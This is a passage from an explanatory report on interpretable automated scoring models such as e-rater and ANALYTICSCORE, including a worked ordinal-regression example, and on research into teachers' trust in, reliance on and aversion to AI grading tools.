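# Simple, explainable scoring models and teachers' trust in educational AI

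## What counts as a simple, explainable scoring model, and what counts as trust?

Automated scoring uses software to score student work, such as a short written answer or an essay. Large testing programmes adopted it to reduce the cost of marking, and it has since moved into ordinary classrooms. There, the software suggests a score, often with comments, and the teacher decides what to do with it. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares such a tool to a new teaching assistant that gives "fast, helpful first-pass feedback", and adds that the final grading decision stays with the teacher.

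The teacher also has to answer for the grade. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary-school students questioned scores that did not match the comments, such as a low grade with warm praise, and their teachers had to interpret the scores for them. That is hard to do without some idea of how the software reached the score. Many researchers therefore hold that teachers will trust a scoring tool, and keep using it, only if they can see how it reaches its scores.

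A scoring model can be divided into features and a scoring rule. Features are measured properties of the student's work, such as the number of words or whether the answer states a given idea, and the scoring rule is the calculation that turns them into a score. In early models, both were easy to inspect. Ellis Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) described a program that counted thirty surface properties of an essay, such as its length and its commas, and combined them in a weighted sum. Over 272 school essays, the sums correlated at .71 with the ratings of four teachers. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used its own essay scorer, e-rater, since 1999. Later models used neural networks, which learn what to measure from essays that people have already scored. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment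 Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) dates this shift to 2016, when one such network beat feature-based systems by 5.6% on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of scores. The newest tools use general-purpose language models, so a teacher can describe the task in ordinary words and ask for a score without anyone training a special model.

### Simple, interpretable, explained

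*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a biology question that asks students to explain how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. One possible scoring rule gives a point for stating that pandas and koalas each depend on one kind of food, a point for stating that pythons eat many kinds of prey, and a point for naming the foods. This model is simple because it has few features and a short calculation. It is also interpretable because a person given the inputs can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, a property that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies almost the same test.

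A teacher who doubts a score of 2 can find the idea the model missed, check whether the student stated it, and redo the sum. How the model detects ideas may stay hidden. In Kim and colleagues' own model, ANALYTICSCORE, a language model decides whether each idea is present, and teachers can inspect only the arithmetic that follows. They can still overrule any single decision, because a person can also judge whether an answer "states that pythons eat many kinds of prey".

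Simplicity and interpretability are different properties of a scoring model, as the second version of e-rater shows. The first version used more than sixty features. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version's simpler rule, a weighted average of ten features rescaled to the range of the test.

Some of the features are hard to understand, though. To compute the one labelled "grammar", the program counts the grammar errors, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, and these steps turn a very lopsided distribution into a roughly normal one. But they also give a 100-word essay with no errors the same grammar value as a 300-word essay with two, because (0 + 1)/100 and (2 + 1)/300 both equal 0.01. A teacher would not guess that from the label. Another feature is a cosine,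 a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the essay's vocabulary matches that of top-scoring essays. The organisation feature is easier to grasp, since it compares the essay with a standard five-paragraph outline and gives nothing extra for a fourth main point. A teacher could therefore follow some of this ten-part sum but would have to trust the rest without understanding it.

ETS did aim for readability, among other goals, and rival systems of the time used dozens or hundreds of features that their makers mostly did not disclose. But a short formula is still unreadable if its features are obscure. Lipton argues that the parts of a model can make sense only if its inputs do, which rules out many models with heavily engineered features. He also denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since any of them can grow too large to follow.

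People can also distrust a model whose features are written in plain language. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, worked with child-welfare screeners who received a risk score from 1 to 20, computed by a linear regression over more than 400 features. People had chosen those features by hand and written them in readable language, but most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the type of model or explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to the screeners unrelated to the risk of abuse. Screeners are not teachers, but an English teacher could easily react in the same way to Page's program. Of its thirty features, the spread of word lengths tracked the teachers' ratings most closely, with a correlation of .53. Page called this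 type of feature a "prox", a measurable stand-in for a quality that a reader cares about, which he called a "trin". A teacher can understand a prox and still not see why a student should gain or lose marks for it.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, with clear features but a calculation that a person cannot follow, which makes them black boxes. Manabe and Hagiwara (2021), in *EXPATS*, built an essay scorer from just three features: the number of words, their average length, and how common they are. Any teacher understands all three, but the score comes from 100 decision trees, each up to five levels deep, with as many as 3,200 end points in total. Manabe and Hagiwara write that feature-based methods such as linear regressions and decision trees are interpretable almost by definition. That may be true of a single small tree, but a hundred of them together are a black box.

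A school that uses a black-box model can ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of the score produced afterwards. Manabe and Hagiwara did this for a second essay scorer, built on the neural network BERT. Their software highlighted the words that carried most weight in a score, such as the misspelling "ting" in a low-scoring essay and rarer words like "predators" in high-scoring ones. The highlighting shows a teacher which words mattered, but not how much each one changed the score or by what calculation. Language models can produce a more fluent explanation, a paragraph of reasons beside the score. Kim and colleagues class such paragraphs as unfaithful, meaning that they need not match the computation that produced the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that some mismatch is unavoidable, because an explanation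 that matched the black box everywhere would itself be a complete model, and nobody would need the black box. Her argument is about fidelity, and an unfaithful explanation may still tell a student something useful about an essay, as Lipton allows.

Teachers who say they understand a tool may also mean that they can predict what it will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people feeds of political posts, each sorted by one of 25 hidden algorithms, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as a person would. Otherwise they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The algorithm's complexity made little difference. When it ranked posts by the number of first-person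 pronouns, a trivial calculation, people's accuracy was within about ten points of chance. When it ranked them by writing quality, as judged by the large language model GPT-4o, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time or better, although unusually few could say exactly what the algorithm was doing.

The participants saw only the results, not the rules, though anyone who knew about the pronoun count could have applied it. A simple rule therefore helps a teacher only if the scoring tool displays it, while a complex model can feel familiar as long as its scores agree with the teacher's own. That familiarity doesn't help the teacher anticipate which answers the model would score differently.

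### Trust, reliance and adoption

The word "trust" is used as broadly as "explainable". Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, in *What Explains Teachers’ Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, define a teacher's trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability by bringing the technology into everyday teaching. Teachers are vulnerable because parents will bring complaints about a wrong grade to them. Trust in this sense is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. For example, *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers’ Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology* (2026) uses a 52-item questionnaire that combines a trust scale with a scale of teaching competence. In that study, 121 schoolteachers answered it before and after a two-day workshop on AI.

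Reliance is a behaviour, what the teacher does with a suggested score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and describes two common measures. One is how often a person's decision agrees with the advice, and the other is how often the person changes an earlier decision after seeing it. The second measure requires people to commit to an answer before the advice appears, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

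What people say about their trust in an AI is only loosely related to how they behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A finding that teachers rate a scoring tool as trustworthy is therefore weak evidence about how they will use its suggested scores.

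The share of accepted suggestions also doesn't show whether the teacher is using the tool well. If a tool scores 100 answers and gets 80 right, one teacher might accept the 80 correct scores and fix the 20 wrong ones, while another accepts 64 of the correct scores and 16 of the wrong ones and changes the rest. Both have accepted 80% of the suggestions, but only the first shows calibrated reliance, which means accepting a tool's scores when they are right and correcting them when they are wrong. (Raees and Papangelis call it appropriate reliance.) The second teacher has let 16 wrong scores through, which is over-reliance, and has overridden 16 correct ones. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to know the right score for every answer and count the errors each teacher corrected.

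Even that count can mislead, because some people would have made the same mistake without the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online participants, over-reliance meant a wrong decision on a question where the AI was also wrong. By this measure, even the control group, who saw no suggestions, had an over-reliance rate, though a lower one. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method that looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. It checks whether people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong and change a wrong answer when the advice is right. They also caution that in 20 of their 22 studies the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and many did tasks outside their expertise. Teachers grading their own subject may behave differently.

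Adoption is the slowest of these to observe, because it means taking a tool into regular use. The evidence for it is how many teachers open the tool, how often, and whether they still do so at the end of the year. Teachers may adopt a tool they don't trust, for instance when their school requires it, and a useful tool can go unused. *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators* (Kizilcec, 2023) gives the example of OU Analyse, a system at Britain's Open University that predicts which students are at risk of failing. The system could substantially benefit disadvantaged students if educators actively used it, but only a fraction of educators were willing to.

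The more a teacher trusts an inaccurate scoring tool, the more of its errors end up in the gradebook. A teacher who accepts every suggestion passes on five wrong scores in a hundred from a tool that is right 95% of the time, and thirty from one that is right 70% of the time. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) offers some evidence of this pattern among undergraduates, who solved programming problems with an assistant that gave some deliberately wrong suggestions. Students who reported more trust afterwards had over-relied more and been worse at telling good suggestions from bad. The study measured trust after the task, so it cannot show that trust caused the errors. Kizilcec argues that developers should not try to maximise educators' trust, partly because over-reliance can later make educators lose trust in a tool. He would rather let trust build through experience.

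### The claim and its parts

The idea that simple, explainable models build teachers' trust dates back to at least 2006. That year, Attali and Burstein argued that a scoring model loses credibility with users when it is hard to describe to them, and that a small set of meaningful features might make automated scoring more acceptable. Kizilcec, however, thinks it is unclear whether educators resist predictive tools because the tools lack explanations or because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. If aversion is the main cause, a readable scoring rule may do little to increase trust.

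Part of the disagreement is about whether readable rules raise trust at all. Testing this requires comparing trust ratings from teachers who see a readable model with ratings from teachers who see a black box, while keeping the scores the same. Otherwise, a difference in ratings might only reflect a difference in scoring quality. Ratings cannot show whether the added trust is well placed, because a clear rule might help a teacher notice that the model missed an idea, or it might reassure the teacher and lead to less checking. Distinguishing these effects requires counting the errors that teachers catch and miss.

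A readable model may also be less accurate. One that is wrong more often gives the teacher more mistakes to find, and could leave students worse off even if every teacher preferred it. Kim and colleagues report that when the US National Center for Education Statistics ran a competition in 2023 to score open-ended mathematics answers automatically, several entries came close to human accuracy but none met the criteria for interpretability. That could mean the two goals conflict. Rudin, writing mostly about medicine and criminal justice, suspects instead that researchers who believe in the conflict stop trying to build readable models.

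## How does a simple scoring model turn a student's answer into a score?

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University built ANALYTICSCORE to show that a scoring model can meet a strict standard of interpretability and still work on real answers. *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (2025) first described the model, and a revised version of the paper appeared in the Association for Computational Linguistics' Findings of ACL 2026. The model scores short answers of one to five sentences. Language models list ideas that students tend to include and then label each answer for each idea. A short calculation turns the labels into a score. The list and the labels come from the text alone, so only the calculation depends on scores that people have given.

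The question about pandas, koalas and pythons is a reading question, although its subject is biology. Students first read an article about the American trade in exotic pets. In the article, traders see reptiles such as pythons as harmless, while biologists warn that these reptiles threaten native ecosystems. The article distinguishes generalists such as pythons, which can live in many habitats and eat many foods, from specialists such as pandas and koalas, which depend on a limited source of food.

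### Listing the ideas

To build the list, Kim and colleagues give the language model GPT-4.1 the question and a thousand student answers. They ask for fifteen short statements that many students make and that distinguish some answers from others. Each statement must be a single claim from the answers, such as "Pythons are generalists". If students write "A because B", GPT-4.1 must list A and B separately.

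Splitting an answer into separate ideas makes each one easier to check, but it loses the connections between them. One student might write that pythons can live in new places because they eat almost anything, while another states both facts without linking them. Both answers contain the same ideas, so they would probably get the same labels and score. A human marker might well give the first student more credit, since markers of short answers look for reasoning as well as correct content.

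Kim and colleagues limit the list to fifteen statements because a longer one would make it harder for a person to take over the model's work. The one exception is a literature question whose markers assess a character trait and the supporting evidence separately, so it has fifteen statements for each part.

The list also differs from a rubric, the guide human markers use to decide what earns credit. A rubric describes what a good answer contains, whereas the list describes what students commonly write, which can include common mistakes. The list can also leave out a good point that few students make, in which case the model cannot give credit for it.

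### Labelling an answer

The language model next compares the answer with each statement on the list. It assigns a 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, a 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and a 0 if it contains no paraphrase, even if it implies the idea. One student's comparison of the three animals was muddled but ended with "Pythons are the generalists." That sentence directly paraphrases the statement "Pythons are generalists", so the answer meets the definition of a 2 for that statement.

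The labels record whether a student states an idea, regardless of whether it is correct. Kim and colleagues told the seven people who did the same labelling by hand for comparison that an answer could contain a direct paraphrase of a statement even if both were wrong. A student who writes that pythons eat many kinds of prey, and contradicts this a sentence later, could therefore still get a 2 for the idea.

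A language model can give different labels to the same answer on different runs. ANALYTICSCORE therefore repeats the labelling and keeps the first label to come up three times, which takes between three and seven runs. Labelling one answer against fifteen ideas takes 45 to 105 runs, and a class of thirty takes 1,350 to 3,150. The cost of a commercial model grows quickly at the scale of a national test, so Kim and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to copy the labels that OpenAI's o4-mini gave to 10,000 pairs of answers and ideas.

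### Adding up the labels

The calculation looks up one number for each idea and adds the numbers together:

$$\eta = w_{1,f(r,c_1)} + w_{2,f(r,c_2)} + \dots + w_{k,f(r,c_k)}$$

Here $r$ is the student's answer, and $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the ideas on the list, so $k$ is usually 15. $f(r,c_1)$ is the label, 0, 1 or 2, that the answer received for the first idea. Each $w$ is a weight, a number that the model learned from answers that people scored. Its first subscript gives the idea and its second gives the label, so $w_{2,1}$ is the weight for partly stating the second idea. The total, $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta), measures how much evidence the answer contains.

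The model then compares the total with a series of learned thresholds, $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on, and gives the score $j$ for which

$$\theta_j \le \eta < \theta_{j+1}$$

The lowest score covers every total below the first threshold, and the highest covers every total at or above the last. On a scale that starts at 0, the score is therefore the number of thresholds the total has reached.

Each idea has three weights, one for each label, so fifteen ideas have 45 weights. Separate weights let the scored answers determine how much credit a partly stated idea earns. Multiplying the label by a single weight would require fewer weights, but a partly stated idea would then always earn half the credit of a fully stated one.

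Statisticians call this method ordinal regression. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (Wieditz, 2023) describes it as using thresholds to divide a hidden continuous quantity into ordered categories. Ordinary linear regression can predict values outside the scale, such as 2.7 when the top mark is 2. It also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. A program could round its predictions to the nearest mark, but *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) shows that rounding amounts to fixing the thresholds halfway between marks. ANALYTICSCORE learns where to put the thresholds, so moving from 1 to 2 can require much more additional evidence than moving from 0 to 1.

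### A worked example

The numbers and the student's answer in this example are invented. Suppose the list for the panda question has only two ideas. Idea A is that pandas and koalas each depend on one kind of food, and idea B is that pythons eat many kinds of prey. The weights for idea A are 0 if it is absent, 0.8 if the student partly states it and 1.6 if the student fully states it. For idea B they are 0, 0.7 and 1.5. An answer scores 1 if its weights total at least 0.9, and 2 if they total at least 2.5.

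A student writes, "Pandas and koalas each live on just one plant. Pythons are different because they will eat lots of things." The language model labels idea A as 2 and idea B as 1. The total is 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3, which is between 0.9 and 2.5, so the answer gets a score of 1.

The teacher reads the answer and decides that "lots of things" is a clear enough way of saying "many kinds of prey". Changing the label for idea B from 1 to 2 makes the total 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1, and the score becomes 2. With only two ideas, every possible result fits in a small table:

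| | B absent (0) | B partly stated (0.7) | B fully stated (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A absent (0)** | 0.0, score 0 | 0.7, score 0 | 1.5, score 1 |
| **A partly stated (0.8)** | 0.8, score 0 | 1.5, score 1 | 2.3, score 1 |
| **A fully stated (1.6)** | 1.6, score 1 | 2.3, score 1 | 3.1, score 2 |

A teacher could explain this rule to a class. Full marks require both ideas in full, one idea in full or both in part earns a 1, and one idea in part earns nothing. With fifteen ideas, there are more than 14 million combinations of labels, and the rule may have no summary this simple. A teacher can still check any one answer by adding fifteen numbers, though this is tedious.

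The thresholds only have meaning relative to the students' totals. Wieditz points out that adding the same amount to the hidden score and to every cut-point leaves the results unchanged. If every total and both thresholds in the example rose by 10, every student would get the same score as before. So a teacher who wants to know how hard it is to earn a 2 has to compare the threshold of 2.5 with the weights, which add up to at most 3.1.

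In the real model, the weights and thresholds come from training on answers that people have already scored. ANALYTICSCORE uses a variant of ordinal regression called "immediate threshold", which uses the two thresholds on either side of the human score. Suppose human markers also gave the answer in the example a 1. Its total of 2.3 is 1.4 above the lower threshold and 0.2 below the upper one. Training adds a penalty for each gap, with a larger penalty for a narrower gap. Here the penalties are about 0.22 for the lower threshold and 0.60 for the upper one. Training then adjusts the weights and thresholds to make the sum of these penalties over all the answers as small as possible.

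Estimating the weights takes a lot of marked work. Kim and colleagues had more than a thousand scored answers to train on for each question, and a teacher with thirty marked answers could not reliably estimate 45 weights. The model for a question would have to come from a test developer or a software company, and its weights would reflect the judgement of the people who marked the training answers. A teacher can read the weights and disagree with them. A weight may be negative if weaker students tend to state the idea it applies to.

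### What the four principles let a teacher do

Kim and colleagues designed ANALYTICSCORE around the principles that an explanation should be *faithful*, *grounded*, *traceable* and *interchangeable*. They derived these principles from the needs of people who take large tests, develop them or use the results. The last group includes educators, though the principles were not written mainly for everyday classroom marking.

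An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the calculation that produced the score. In the example, the teacher sees the whole calculation. The total is 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3, which is 0.2 below the threshold of 2.5, so the answer got a 1. Idea A already has its highest weight, so only a higher label for idea B could raise the score.

*Grounded* means that a person can understand the features and identify them in the student's work. The teacher can point to the words "lots of things" and ask whether they express idea B. Kim and colleagues contrast such features with a numerical measure of how similar two sentences are, which is harder to interpret.

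The essay scorer *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also has a model score an essay on separate, readable judgements, then computes the grade from those alone. Machine-learning researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. Some of its eight judgements, which include grammar, thesis clarity, critical thinking and fluency, are harder to check than others. Two teachers could easily disagree about how much critical thinking an essay shows, and neither could settle the matter by pointing to a sentence. They would agree more easily on whether a student has said that pythons eat many kinds of prey.

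*Traceable* means that the scoring consists of separate steps, each with a clear purpose and clear inputs. A teacher who disagrees with a score can find the step that went wrong. The list of ideas might be missing one that the student expressed, a label might be wrong, or the weight for an idea might be too low. In the example, the addition and the label for idea A are correct, which leaves the label for idea B to check. If a black-box model had given the same answer a 1, the teacher could only have disagreed with the score as a whole.

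*Interchangeable* means that a person can take over any step and pass the result to the next. The teacher does this by replacing one label and letting the model redo the sum. Kim and colleagues use the same operation to generate a line explaining how the score would change if a label were different.

Taking over the whole labelling step is much slower. In Kim and colleagues' study, seven people each took 2.5 to 3.5 hours to assign 150 labels, or about 60 to 84 seconds per label. At that speed, a teacher would need 15 to 21 minutes to label one answer for fifteen ideas, and 7.5 to 10.5 hours for a class of thirty. A teacher who knows the question well would probably be faster, but stepping in is still mainly useful for correcting a few doubtful labels.

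In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that suggests corrections of this kind change scores. Their model also labels answers on readable concepts before it computes a grade. They replaced the labels the model was most confident about with wrong, random or correct ones, and compared the resulting grades with human grades. When they replaced the most labels, wrong or random ones lowered accuracy by 30 to 45 percentage points on all three sets of answers, so the grade does depend on the labels.

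Replacing the model's labels with correct ones, however, improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. One likely reason is that the simulation replaced the labels the model was most confident in, many of which were probably already right. Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason: the grading step was trained on the model's own imperfect labels, so perfect ones differed slightly from its training data. No teachers took part, and a teacher who corrects only the labels that look wrong might improve accuracy more.

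The same mismatch could affect ANALYTICSCORE, whose weights also come from training on a language model's labels. Suppose the language model regularly gives a 1 to phrases like "lots of things", while human markers give those answers full credit. Training would then raise the weight for partly stating idea B nearly to the weight for fully stating it. The teacher's correction from 1 to 2 would be right but would hardly change the total.

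### Where the readability stops

The teacher in the example can see that the language model gave idea B a 1 and can check that label against the answer, but cannot see how the language model produced it. The word "things" may have been too vague to count as "prey", or the shortness of the sentence may have affected the label.

The language model writes an explanation of up to 100 words with each label, but ANALYTICSCORE discards it. Kim and colleagues use the explanation only as a prompting technique to get better labels. Discarding it is consistent with their first principle, since the text might not describe how the language model really chose the label, but it leaves the teacher without any stated reason for the 1. A label also looks the same whether the vote was three to none or three to two, so the teacher cannot tell which labels were close calls.

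The hidden labelling makes it hard to know whether the model treats students alike. If one student writes that pythons eat "lots of things" and another that they eat "anything they can catch", a teacher would expect both answers to get the same label for idea B. The weights and thresholds can't confirm this, so the teacher would have to find both answers and compare their labels. Inconsistency is a particular risk with the middle label, on which the language models generally agreed least with Kim and colleagues' human labellers.

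A wrong label can also make an explanation misleading. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their essay scorer's explanations are only as reliable as the judgements that go into them. In the panda example, the explanation before the teacher's correction showed the calculation accurately, but it was based on a label that the teacher thought was wrong, that the answer only partly stated idea B. A teacher who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this problem.

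Zhao and colleagues describe labels for open-ended answers as noisy and subjective, because markers disagree, the parts of a rubric overlap and answers can be ambiguous. To reduce the effect of bad labels, their model adjusts them statistically before it computes the grade, and uses related concepts to correct one another. Each adjusted value can depend on all the others, through a grid of up to 64 learned numbers, although the training pushes the links between concepts towards zero. A teacher can still change a label and see the grade respond, but one change may now alter the adjusted values of several other concepts, and the teacher could no longer easily calculate the grade by hand.

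## Why might a teacher trust a rule they can follow?

A teacher could come to trust a readable scoring rule because its scores make sense or because the teacher learns to predict them. The rule may also make scores easier to check, correct, and explain to a student or parent. Each reason needs its own evidence, because a tool can offer one of these benefits without the others. For instance, a black-box tool with an editable score box lets a teacher correct a grade without understanding how the tool produced it.

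### Understanding the score

In the panda example, a teacher can see that an answer got a 1 because the model found one idea in full and the other only in part. A teacher might give the same mark for the same reason, so the score looks like competent marking. If this happens often enough, the teacher starts to think the tool itself is competent and becomes more willing to accept its next score.

*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 41 practising chemistry teachers. The model links how well teachers understand an explanation, how much they trust the tool, and whether they accept its recommendations. It builds on Hoff and Bashir's 2015 account of trust in automation, which distinguishes a person's general tendency to trust machines from trust that depends on the situation and on experience with a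 particular system. In this model, explanations affect trust through understanding, so an explanation that teachers cannot follow should do little to increase trust.

Each teacher judged several kinds of explanation, and all three measures correlated positively. The teachers also found chemistry explanations easier to understand than data explanations. A chemistry explanation might be that a student confuses moles with grams, while a data explanation might be that the student's answers resemble those of a certain group.

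Among 41 teachers, those who understood an explanation better also tended to trust the tool more, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the correlation does not show that understanding led to trust. Teachers who already trust a tool may read its explanations generously and report understanding them, or a liking for technology may raise both ratings. With so few people, the strength of the link is also uncertain. If each teacher gave one pair of ratings and the correlation was .5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .23 to .70. Differences in understanding would then account for between about a twentieth and a half of the differences in trust.

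The comparison between kinds of explanation is more reliable because the same teachers judged all of them. The advantage of subject explanations therefore cannot come from more knowledgeable teachers having seen them.

Earlier interviews also suggest that teachers respond well to explanations in terms of their own work. Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron (2024), in *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, showed twelve teachers software that sorts students into groups with similar gaps in their knowledge. The software explained the groups by displaying which test questions best separated them. Most of the teachers accepted this explanation, and one valued learning that a particular question was critical. Three accepted the explanation of the individual groups but not the chart that displayed it. One of these three wanted a sentence instead, saying that most of this group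 had answered the question correctly and the other groups had not. Three teachers could not decide about a version that covered all the groups at once, and one of them said, "I have to try it myself to trust it".

If this preference carries over to scoring, a statement such as "Pythons are generalists" should mean more to a teacher than e-rater's logarithm of grammar errors. Even then, the teacher might not trust the score.

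An experiment could test that last step directly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial that randomly assigns schoolteachers to grade with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade and a brief explanation. Because both AI groups see the same grade, any difference between those groups should come from the explanation.

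The same team's *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) hints that understanding an AI's reasons may matter less to teachers than believing it is competent. When the AI's mark was too harsh, teachers' ratings of its ability helped to explain why they let the mark stand, but their ratings of how well they understood its reasons did not. When the mark was too lenient, both ratings helped to explain why they let it stand. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the evidence is only suggestive.

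### Predicting what the tool will do

A teacher who has used the panda model for a while may learn that it gives only partial credit for vague wording. The teacher can then guess that a student who writes "lots of things" will lose marks, read the vaguely worded answers closely and skim the rest. The tool rarely surprises the teacher, so the teacher becomes more willing to depend on it.

Popowski and colleagues argue that simplicity is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an algorithm predictable. In their theory, people can predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An available algorithm uses an idea that comes readily to mind. A compact algorithm can be thought of as a single idea, however many calculations it involves. An aligned algorithm applies the idea much as people would themselves.

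Their experiment with hidden ranking algorithms fits this theory well. Participants correctly predicted the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest algorithm that didn't. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no detectable benefit. For example, ranking posts by their share of commas is simple and precise, but few people think to look for commas.

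Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that closely or completely matched their algorithm. Those with a complete match then correctly predicted 97.5% of its choices, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. A scoring tool that displays its rule saves teachers from having to work it out, but the rule still has to be simple. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people can become worse at predicting a model after seeing how it works if the explanation is too complicated to hold in mind.

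Fifteen ideas with 45 weights may be too complicated for a parent to follow. A teacher who has taught the topic for years might treat the fifteen ideas as parts of one, such as why pythons can spread to new places and pandas cannot. Popowski and colleagues compare this expertise to chess, where experienced players remember positions better than novices because they see groups of pieces instead of single ones. By the same reasoning, a teacher could predict the scores of a neural network that grades answers for understanding, as long as its scoring reflects the teacher's idea of what understanding looks like.

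Teachers would need to make harder predictions about a marking tool than participants made in this experiment. The participants compared posts that the algorithm had ranked very far apart, which is like predicting that a blank answer will score below an excellent one. Teachers would benefit more from predicting how the tool will score borderline answers and where it will make mistakes. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that detecting errors often requires knowledge of an algorithm's inner workings, which their participants did not need.

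Some participants also predicted well for the wrong reasons. One placed the shorter post higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm ranked posts by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. A teacher could make the same mistake with a scoring tool after noticing that long answers usually score well. The teacher would predict scores well and feel confident until the tool gave a long, wrong answer a low score or a short, correct answer a high one.

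Popowski and colleagues measured how well people could predict an algorithm's output, but not how much they trusted it. They cite other research for the claim that people trust algorithms more when they can predict them, so their own experiment supports only the part of the argument about prediction.

### Checking the score against one's own judgement

A teacher can check a score by reading the student's answer, deciding which ideas it contains and comparing them with the model's labels. Each match is a little evidence that the tool works, and each mismatch is evidence that it does not. Trust based on these checks should therefore grow if the tool is good and shrink if it is poor, which makes it more useful than trust based on a fluent explanation.

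Teachers seem to fall back on their own knowledge when a tool is poor. Szymanski and colleagues studied an AI that writes the incorrect answer options for multiple-choice questions. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) reports their finding that when the AI performed badly, teachers preferred to rely on their subject expertise over the explanations.

However, a mismatch may reduce trust more than a match increases it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. Seeing the algorithm perform made them especially reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed the human.

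Readable rules make more of a tool's mistakes visible. Suppose a teacher would have given an answer a 2 and the tool suggests a 1. If the tool is a black box, the teacher might put this down to ordinary disagreement between markers. If the tool shows its labels, the teacher can see that it missed a sentence any colleague would have noticed. The readable tool would then look worse even if both were equally accurate.

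An experiment in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found a similar double standard in education. Experts read conflicting explanations about students, which came from either two models or two human teaching assistants. As the conflict grew, the experts trusted the models less, but their trust in the teaching assistants stayed the same, even though the reasoning was identical. Some experts were willing to act on a model's reasons for helping a student even when they did not trust the model.

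Teachers may also prefer human advice before they have seen a tool make any mistake. Kaufmann and Budescu (2019), in *Algorithm Aversion by Teachers?*, asked Swiss teachers to decide which student should get extra mathematics tutoring. In one experiment with 164 teachers, most received advice from a school counsellor, a computerised expert model or both. Teachers who had only the counsellor's advice followed it 62% of the time, and those who had only the model's followed it 56% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

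In a second experiment, 99 practising teachers and 63 trainees received advice only if they asked for it, and they mostly decided without any. When they asked for a single source, they chose the counsellor in 113 of 137 cases (82.5%). Practising teachers and trainees behaved almost identically, so aversion may not fade as younger teachers enter the profession. The aversion showed mainly in which advice teachers looked for, and much less in how they used advice they were shown. A scoring tool that displays its suggestions automatically resembles the first experiment, while one that teachers have to open resembles the second. Aversion might therefore keep teachers from adopting a tool without making them more critical of its scores.

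*Algorithm appreciation or aversion?* (Kaufmann, 2021) reports the same preference for a counsellor among trainees and practising teachers. The practising teachers knew little about computerised expert models, but thought one would give better advice than a person on certain kinds of task. Their preference therefore depends on the task, and some of it may reflect unfamiliarity. These experiments cannot show whether a readable rule would reduce the preference, because the advice only recommended a student.

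In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Teachers marking their own subject are not lay people and can weigh the machine's judgement against their own, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every teacher starts out sceptical.

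### Correcting the score

Teachers may lose less trust in a tool over its mistakes if they can correct it. They can then fix a wrong label like the one in the panda example in a few seconds, rather than having to accept a wrong score or give up the tool.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In three studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an expert-built algorithm, with a financial incentive to forecast accurately.

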